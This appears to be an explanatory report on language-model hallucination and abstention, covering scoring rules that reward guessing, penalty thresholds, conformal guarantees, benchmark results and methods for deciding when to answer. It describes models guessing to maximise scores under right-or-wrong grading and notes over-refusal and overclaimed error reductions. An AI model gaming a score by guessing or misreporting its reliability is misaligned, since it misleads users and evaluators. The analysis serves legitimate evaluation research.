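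A gate based on agreement therefore misses errors the model makes consistently. A gate trained only on valid text can't be perfect in general, for the same reason that automatic hallucination detection requires an identifiable collection of languages.

Even with a good gate, developers may leave abstention switched off if it lowers the scores by which they compare models. In the third sense, then, abstention is available only if the scoring rule sometimes makes it the best choice. (Refusing a dangerous request is a separate matter, since the system may well know the answer, and Ravikumar recommends scoring such refusals separately.)

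### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". The expected score from giving an answer is then the probability the test-taker assigns to that answer being correct. There are finitely many possible answers and at least one is correct, so these probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one is above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however uncertain the test-taker is.

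A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will, on average, get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will outscore a model that always answers "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues point out that giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds nothing.

Many influential tests give no credit for abstaining. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, Ravikumar notes that blind guessing scores 25% on average and abstaining scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty.

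The usual remedy is to penalize errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero exactly when p(1 + L) > L, so the test-taker should answer only if p is above the threshold

t = L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
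|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Awarding t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentives. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, as in the Nature version.)

Only an infinite penalty would make zero error the best policy. Even when L is 9, the test-taker should give an answer that has a 5% chance of being wrong.

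The right penalty for an error also depends on how much harm the error does. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for an elevator. They propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question, so that the same model can guess when the penalty for errors is low and abstain when it is high.

A simple safeguard is to have a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. Whether this looks worthwhile depends on how answers are scored. In a test on 4,326 factual questions, the safeguard reduced the share that Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly from 37% to 34%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.14 to 0.17. The other three models tested showed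 the same pattern.

But users rarely state a penalty, so a model often has to estimate how serious an error would be. The threshold also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% confident in a false answer will still give it when L is 9.

### Passing on the powers-of-two collection

A system that abstains avoids errors by answering fewer questions. Suppose it has seen statements 1 to 7 and many powers of two, and users ask whether each statement from 1 to 1,000 is true. It can be certain of 14 statements: the ten powers of two in this range, which are true under every candidate, and 3, 5, 6 and 7, which it has seen. It can't be certain of the other 986, because they are all false if the target is L_7 and all true if it is N.

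| Response to the 986 uncertain statements | Result if the target is L_7 | Result if the target is N |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 986 wrong | all right |
| "False" | all right | 986 wrong |
| "I don't know" | 14 right, 986 unanswered | 14 right, 986 unanswered |

Abstaining prevents errors whichever target is correct, but the system then answers only 1.4% of the questions. More examples will let it confirm more statements, but it can never safely answer "false", because N always remains possible. If the target is N, the statements it can confirm at any time have density zero.

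A pass has the same effect on a generator. Passing instead of outputting 9 avoids a hallucination if the target is L_7, but withholds a true statement if the target is N. Passing doesn't get around the impossibility theorem either, because a learner could ignore the pass and use the rest of the generator's support to identify K as before.

A scoring rule with a threshold could justify answering "true" if N were probable enough, but the examples don't supply that probability.

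### Provable answers that a system must still miss

The system abstains on the powers-of-two collection because it lacks information. Imamura proves that abstaining can also have a drawback when the answers follow from known axioms.

A consistent set of axioms for arithmetic proves some sentences and refutes others (that is, proves their negations). Gödel and Rosser showed that it also leaves some undecided. No program that always responds can answer "yes" to every provable sentence, answer "no" to every refutable one, and abstain on the rest.

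The reason is that the provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable. Two disjoint sets are computably inseparable if no program that always finishes can sort everything into two groups so that each group contains all of one set. If the program we hoped for existed, it would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by putting every sentence to which it answered "yes" in one group and all other sentences in the other.

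A variation on the halting argument shows why the separation is impossible. Write a program P that asks the system about the sentence "P outputs 1". If the system answers "yes", P outputs 0, and if it answers "no" or "I don't know", P outputs 1. P always finishes, and the axioms are strong enough to settle what any finished program outputs. There are three cases:

- If the system answers "yes", the sentence is refutable and the answer is wrong.
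- If the system answers "no", the sentence is provable and the answer is wrong.
- If the system answers "I don't know", the sentence is provable and the system has failed to cover it.

An error-free system must therefore abstain on some questions that the axioms settle. There must be infinitely many of these, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could add the missing answers by hand and the system would no longer need to abstain on any of them. Imamura concludes that the set of guaranteed answers "may have to be sharply restricted", but the theorem doesn't determine how sharply. The questions a system abstains on could be as rare as the errors in Suzuki and colleagues' reply.

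This version of the theorem doesn't apply to a system that may run forever. Such a system can go through all possible proofs one by one and answer when it finds a proof or a refutation. It will eventually answer every question that the axioms settle, but on the others it will search forever without answering or abstaining. A time limit ensures that it always responds, but it must then abstain when a proof takes too long to find. Imamura shows that for some more complex pairs of sets, even a program that may run forever can't answer correctly for every member of both sets.

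The obstacle disappears for simpler theories in which a program can decide every sentence, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. But deciding its sentences can take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential of their length, and Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli list this task among the problems on which time-limited models must fail. An error-free system with a deadline therefore needs to abstain on some sentences even here.

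### What conformal abstention guarantees

Developers who accept some errors can choose how often a system answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical method called conformal prediction for this purpose. The developer collects n calibration questions with known answers and has the model answer each one. A scoring function then measures the uncertainty of each response, for example by how low a probability the model assigned to its words.

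For the system to answer a share 1 − α of questions, the developer sets a cutoff τ at the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the n calibration scores. The system answers a new question only if its uncertainty score is at most τ. With 999 calibration questions and a target of 60%, τ is the 600th smallest score. If the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the system answers with probability 60%. In general, the probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

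This participation guarantee has nothing to do with truth, and a random score would satisfy it equally well. Xu, Chen and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, on the probability that an answer is correct when the system gives one:

P(correct | answered) ≥ (1 − β)/(1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · c/n.

Here c is the number of calibration questions the model gets right, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those correct answers whose scores are no higher than τ. Suppose the model gets 500 of the 999 questions right, and 450 of the correct answers meet the cutoff. The bound is then about 75%, so up to a quarter of the system's answers may still be wrong, compared with about half when the model answers everything. The system abstains on 40% of questions, including a tenth of those it would have got right.

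An earlier approach by Yadkori and colleagues limits the probability that a system answers a question and gets it wrong. A system can keep that probability low by answering rarely, even if most of its answers are false. A bound on how often the system is right when it does answer is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

Both guarantees from Xu, Chen and colleagues require the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could arrive is equally likely. The proofs also assume that no two uncertainty scores are equal and that the model always gives the same response to the same question. In addition, the correctness bound treats c/n as the exact probability of a correct answer, but with 999 questions c/n is only an estimate and could easily be off by three percentage points.

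Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet in practice. A cutoff set on questions about country capitals gives no guarantee for questions about strangers' birthdays. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets thresholds on held-out questions, but explicitly does not claim that a conformal guarantee holds after such a change. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over questions, so accuracy can be much lower on a particular subject.

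To make no errors on an open-ended range of questions, a system must therefore sometimes abstain. But a system that says "I don't know" to everything also makes no errors, and it isn't useful, so an error rate means little unless it is reported with the share of questions the system answers.

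## Measured reductions in false answers and their cost in coverage and variety

Models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer GPT-5-mini answered 22%, according to figures that Kalai and colleagues published in 2025. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 26%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer about half the questions.

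For their Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, first on the plain questions and then on the same questions with an added line telling the model never to abstain.

| Model and run | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
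| GPT-5-mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |

When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini does only slightly better, so nearly all of the difference in their error rates comes from its declining to answer more often. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions and got only about 9% of those right. Declining had therefore avoided roughly ten false answers for every correct one it gave up. That is a good trade for almost any user, though more than half of the answers it gave without being told to guess were still wrong.

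### A second answer as a check

The main experiment in the Nature paper, run in February 2026, tested the safeguard of abstaining when a model's two answers disagree. It used the same questions and four larger models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model judged whether its own two answers were consistent, and if they were, the system gave the first one.

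Kalai and colleagues published each model's average score with no penalty for errors and with a penalty of one point. The difference between the two scores is the error rate, so the full breakdown can be worked out to within a point or two:

| Model | Unaided: right / wrong / no answer | With the check: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
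| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check cut errors by a third to two thirds, but every model also lost correct answers. For each correct answer lost, the check prevented two to four false ones. A user who minds a false answer at least half as much as they value a correct one would want the check.

The questions in these runs included no scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues then repeated the runs with the rule written into each question, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error. They expressed each penalty as the equivalent credit for abstaining, such as 75% for a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 0, where the model must never abstain, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of withholding them.

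| Model | Penalty 0: unaided | Penalty 0: with check | Penalty 1: unaided | Penalty 1: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When the question stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Stating the rule also helped the models without the check. Under a one-point penalty, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

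At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four unaided models scored below zero, the score a system would get by answering "I don't know" to everything. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the question included an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident.

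The check can make up for some of this overconfidence. When scored with a penalty of 3, the answers Gemini 3 Pro gave with the check and no stated rule score about 0.34, clearly better than not answering. By the same calculation, GPT-5 scores about zero and the other two models score below zero. At a penalty of 9, all four fall below zero, because even Gemini's remaining answers were wrong about one time in eight.

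The experiment compares scoring rules and was not designed to rank companies. Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and did not adjust for cost, and the check needs three calls to the model instead of one. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### The newest models

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, also counts abstentions. Its factual questions cover business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always declines to answer scores 0. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0.

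A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67. This revised version is harder for most models because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Models score almost the same on its published and private questions, so memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the gains.

Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. Its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9% or so. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, of two earlier models tested on the older questions, Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5 and got more right, but also made more errors.

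| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | older set | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | older set | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points. The newer model was guessing more, and the net score didn't change. With Fable 5.2, the error rate roughly halved and accuracy rose by 12 points, on a question set where most models score lower. Abstention can't account for that improvement, since the share of questions without a full answer stayed at 9%, so the gain apparently reflects greater knowledge.

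Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest "hallucination rate" on the test, at 4%. Artificial Analysis uses this term for the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, so Gemini 4 gives a false answer to at most about 4% of all questions. But the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2. Gemini 4's net score is therefore no higher than 64, which means that it gets at most about two thirds of the questions right and leaves roughly a third or more without a full answer. Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers but at least three times as many false ones, so which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does.

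The same definition gives Fable 5.2 a hallucination rate of about 57%, although it is wrong on only 12% of questions, because the rate is calculated only over questions the model gets wrong or declines. A model that gets 90% right, 5% wrong and declines the rest has a hallucination rate of 50%. One that gets 10% right, 9% wrong and declines the rest has a rate of 10%, even though nearly half of its answers are false. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no Māori can decline every question in that language, while one with a little Māori has to estimate its confidence each time.

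Published hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, differ widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI's launch announcement gave a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell at the same time from 12.2% to 9.4%, and that OpenAI went on changing the metric afterwards. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Both sets of figures show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers can tell almost nothing about how often the model will be wrong from a hallucination rate without knowing its denominator and test questions.

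### Following a stated rule

If models could apply any threshold they were given, users could set the balance between errors and coverage. The four large models in the Nature experiment moved in the right direction as the threshold rose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined whether such a shift means that a model is applying the threshold, and found that in small open models it mostly doesn't.

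Moon tested twelve checkpoints (versions saved at successive stages of training) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording. With the threshold at 75%, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention but instead reduced it by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the mention of abstaining and not to the threshold.

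Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule and has fixed beliefs can't decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%. Without the added line, checkpoints made this kind of inconsistent decision on up to 40% of questions.

A model might fail to apply the threshold because it can't estimate how likely its answer is to be right. To test this, Moon gave the model its own answer, told it the answer was, for example, 80% likely to be correct, and asked whether to give it. The model should then answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. So they failed even at comparing two numbers in the prompt, which is much easier than judging their own knowledge.

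Moon's results explain why a rise in abstention is weak evidence of good judgment. A developer could report that a new instruction had sharply reduced errors when the model had merely stopped answering. Moon's models are small, though, and the large ones in the Nature experiment did respond to the threshold, so current systems may not share the small models' near-total insensitivity to it.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model estimate whether its own answer was true, corrected those estimates using questions with known answers, and released an answer only if the corrected estimate exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore can't increase coverage. When the correction used the same questions as the test, this method clearly beat the one-line instruction at a threshold of 50%. When the correction used one set of trivia questions and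 the test used another, the method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75%. Conformal guarantees have the same weakness when the questions change.

### Learning when to abstain

Developers can also train for better decisions about when to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The first trained the model itself by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, penalized errors and neither rewarded nor penalized abstaining. The second left the model's answers unchanged and trained a separate selector to choose which ones to release.

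The selector learned from 2,000 trivia questions. The model gave four answers to each, and a program marked every answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. This produced 8,000 labeled examples, including many plausible falsehoods from the model, which are useful negative examples in the sense of the limit theorems.

Terven and colleagues compared the selector with a simpler filter that used the original model's own confidence, corrected on 500 other questions. On 2,000 new questions from the same trivia collection, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the results were:

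| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence filter | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% | 14.5% |

The selector released about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions without adding errors. In this comparison, better reliability didn't reduce coverage, because the selector was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, the consistency check in the Nature experiment uses no new information about which answers are true, and it always rejected some correct ones.

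The selector's gain only partly carried over to NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. There it still beat the confidence filter but scored below a system that always abstains. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains on either collection, though the training runs were too small to show what a large developer could achieve. The grading also counted correct answers as wrong if they were worded differently from the reference. A partial human review supported the result on the trivia questions.

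### How the decision forms inside a model

To abstain well, a model needs some internal signal that its answer is unreliable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* measures that signal in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model produces its first word, it has a score for every possible next token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase such as "Don't know". A positive difference, or margin, favours answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

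They computed this margin for questions with an answer and for questions without one, such as a question about a passage that lacks the information. The models separated the two kinds fairly well. If one question of each kind is picked at random, the answerable one has the higher margin 81% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and on those the model was inclined to invent an answer. This share ranged from 11% to 41% across models.

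The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of a model's processing components to find which ones were responsible. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then applied pressure to push every gate open or shut. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure, typically about 5% of the total.

The late signals for abstention are often too weak, but amplifying the components that favor abstaining by a factor of a thousand barely changed how often the models answered unanswerable questions. Amplifying the components that favor answering by a factor of ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions.

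A small program did succeed by reading the activity of these components and deciding whether the model should answer. Trained on labeled examples, it made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the model's own margin, and it cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The gains carried over to other question sets and to models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. Like Terven and colleagues' selector, it improved reliability without making the system decline more answerable questions. However, the tests used questions that nobody could answer from the material given, and these may be easier to recognize than questions about real facts the model has never learned.

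### Coverage, repetition and mode collapse

The trade-off between false answers and coverage is therefore easy to observe. It appears whenever a developer makes a given system more cautious, and it shrinks when the system gets better information about which of its answers are true. It is not the trade-off in the impossibility theorem, which is about mode collapse. Three different things can look like a loss of breadth:

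- **Over-refusal** means declining a question when the chance of a correct answer is high enough to justify an attempt.
- **Repetitiveness** means giving the same few valid answers most of the time, while others remain possible but rare.
- **Mode collapse**, in the formal sense, means that some valid answers have a probability of exactly zero.

The SimpleQA runs show that declining to answer need not involve mode collapse. When the models were told to guess, the share of correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% for GPT-5-mini and from 37% to 46% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the models could already produce correct answers to some of the questions they had declined. This was not clearly over-refusal, because Claude Opus 4.5 guessed correctly on roughly a quarter of the questions it had declined. If a wrong answer is penalized as much as a correct one is rewarded, declining those questions was the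 better choice on average.

Short factual questions can't reveal repetitiveness, because each has only one correct answer, but we can calculate how the consistency check affects open-ended requests. Suppose a user asks for the name of a French town, and the check releases an answer only if the model gives the same town twice. A town that the model names half the time gets through in 25% of attempts, and one that it names a tenth of the time gets through in 1%. The check therefore makes the common answer 25 times as frequent as the rare one, up from five times, although both are correct. If the model chose evenly among 100 towns, the check would block 99% of its correct answers.

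A judge that accepts two different true answers as compatible would avoid this, but it would also accept two different false ones. Agreement is a sign of truth only when there is a single right answer. When a request has many right answers, a method that relies on agreement gains accuracy but loses variety, much as we would expect from the theorems. It still doesn't produce mode collapse in the formal sense, because any town the model can name once could also come up twice and pass the check.

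None of the experiments above measures this loss of variety. The closest evidence is Miao and Kearns' experiment with repeated training examples, but they didn't count how many different facts the model could still produce. A direct test would be to send the same open-ended request many times, before and after a change that reduces errors, and count the different true answers. This would detect repetitiveness, but no practical number of outputs can establish that a valid answer has become impossible. An answer with a probability of one in a million, for example, would need about three million requests to have a 95% chance of appearing.

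### Which limit binds now

The impossibility theorem for full breadth doesn't explain any of these error rates, since it sets no minimum rate of error and doesn't apply to facts such as birthdays, where one answer rules out all the others.

The error floor for facts seen once is a more plausible explanation, but a direct comparison would require the singleton rate of the facts in the test, which outsiders can't measure for a commercial model. However, one line in the prompt changed GPT-5-mini's error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%, while its training data, and therefore the singleton rate, stayed the same. The floor therefore can't determine the finished model's error rate. The model gets below any such floor by abstaining, as the theory allows.

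When a model may abstain, the missing information behind the floor limits coverage instead of forcing errors. Without the knowledge to answer more questions, the model can only replace false answers with abstentions. If it may not abstain, the errors return. When the four models in the Nature experiment were told never to abstain, they failed to give a correct answer to between 27% and 53% of the questions, even with two attempts and a choice between them. Outside sources can relieve this limit where the answer is on record, but they can't supply a birthday that nobody has published. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that some models were already close to 100% on SimpleQA, probably because they could look the answers up.

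For current models, the most immediate limit on errors is how well they recognize the questions they can't answer. Fable 5.2 fails to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, and on more than half of those it gives a false one. If it declined all the questions in that 21%, its net score would rise from 67 to 79 without its learning any new facts. Gemini 4 gives a false answer to only about 4% of the questions it fails to get right, so no theorem prevents a model from declining such questions far more often than Fable 5.2 does. How many correct answers a model must give up to reach that rate is still an open question, but the trained selectors suggest that the number can fall.

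Some remaining errors have little to do with missing facts. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models answer an easy question correctly every time it is asked. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scores 92.4%. The floor for rare facts doesn't apply to simple arithmetic, which follows a learnable rule. If the test asked each question 100 times, an error in about one answer in 1,300 would be enough to produce that score. Such a model is almost always right for a person asking once, but it still gives a company that runs millions of queries a steady supply of false answers. There is also little reason for it to abstain on these questions, because it is normally right about them.

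Most of these tests use another language model to grade the answers, and the grader's mistakes matter more as error rates fall. Moon checked one grader against carefully reviewed labels and found that the two agreed on 97.1% of replies. With a grader like that, a measured error rate of 2% or 4% is about as large as the grader's own error rate, so a further improvement of a point or two could come from grading mistakes.
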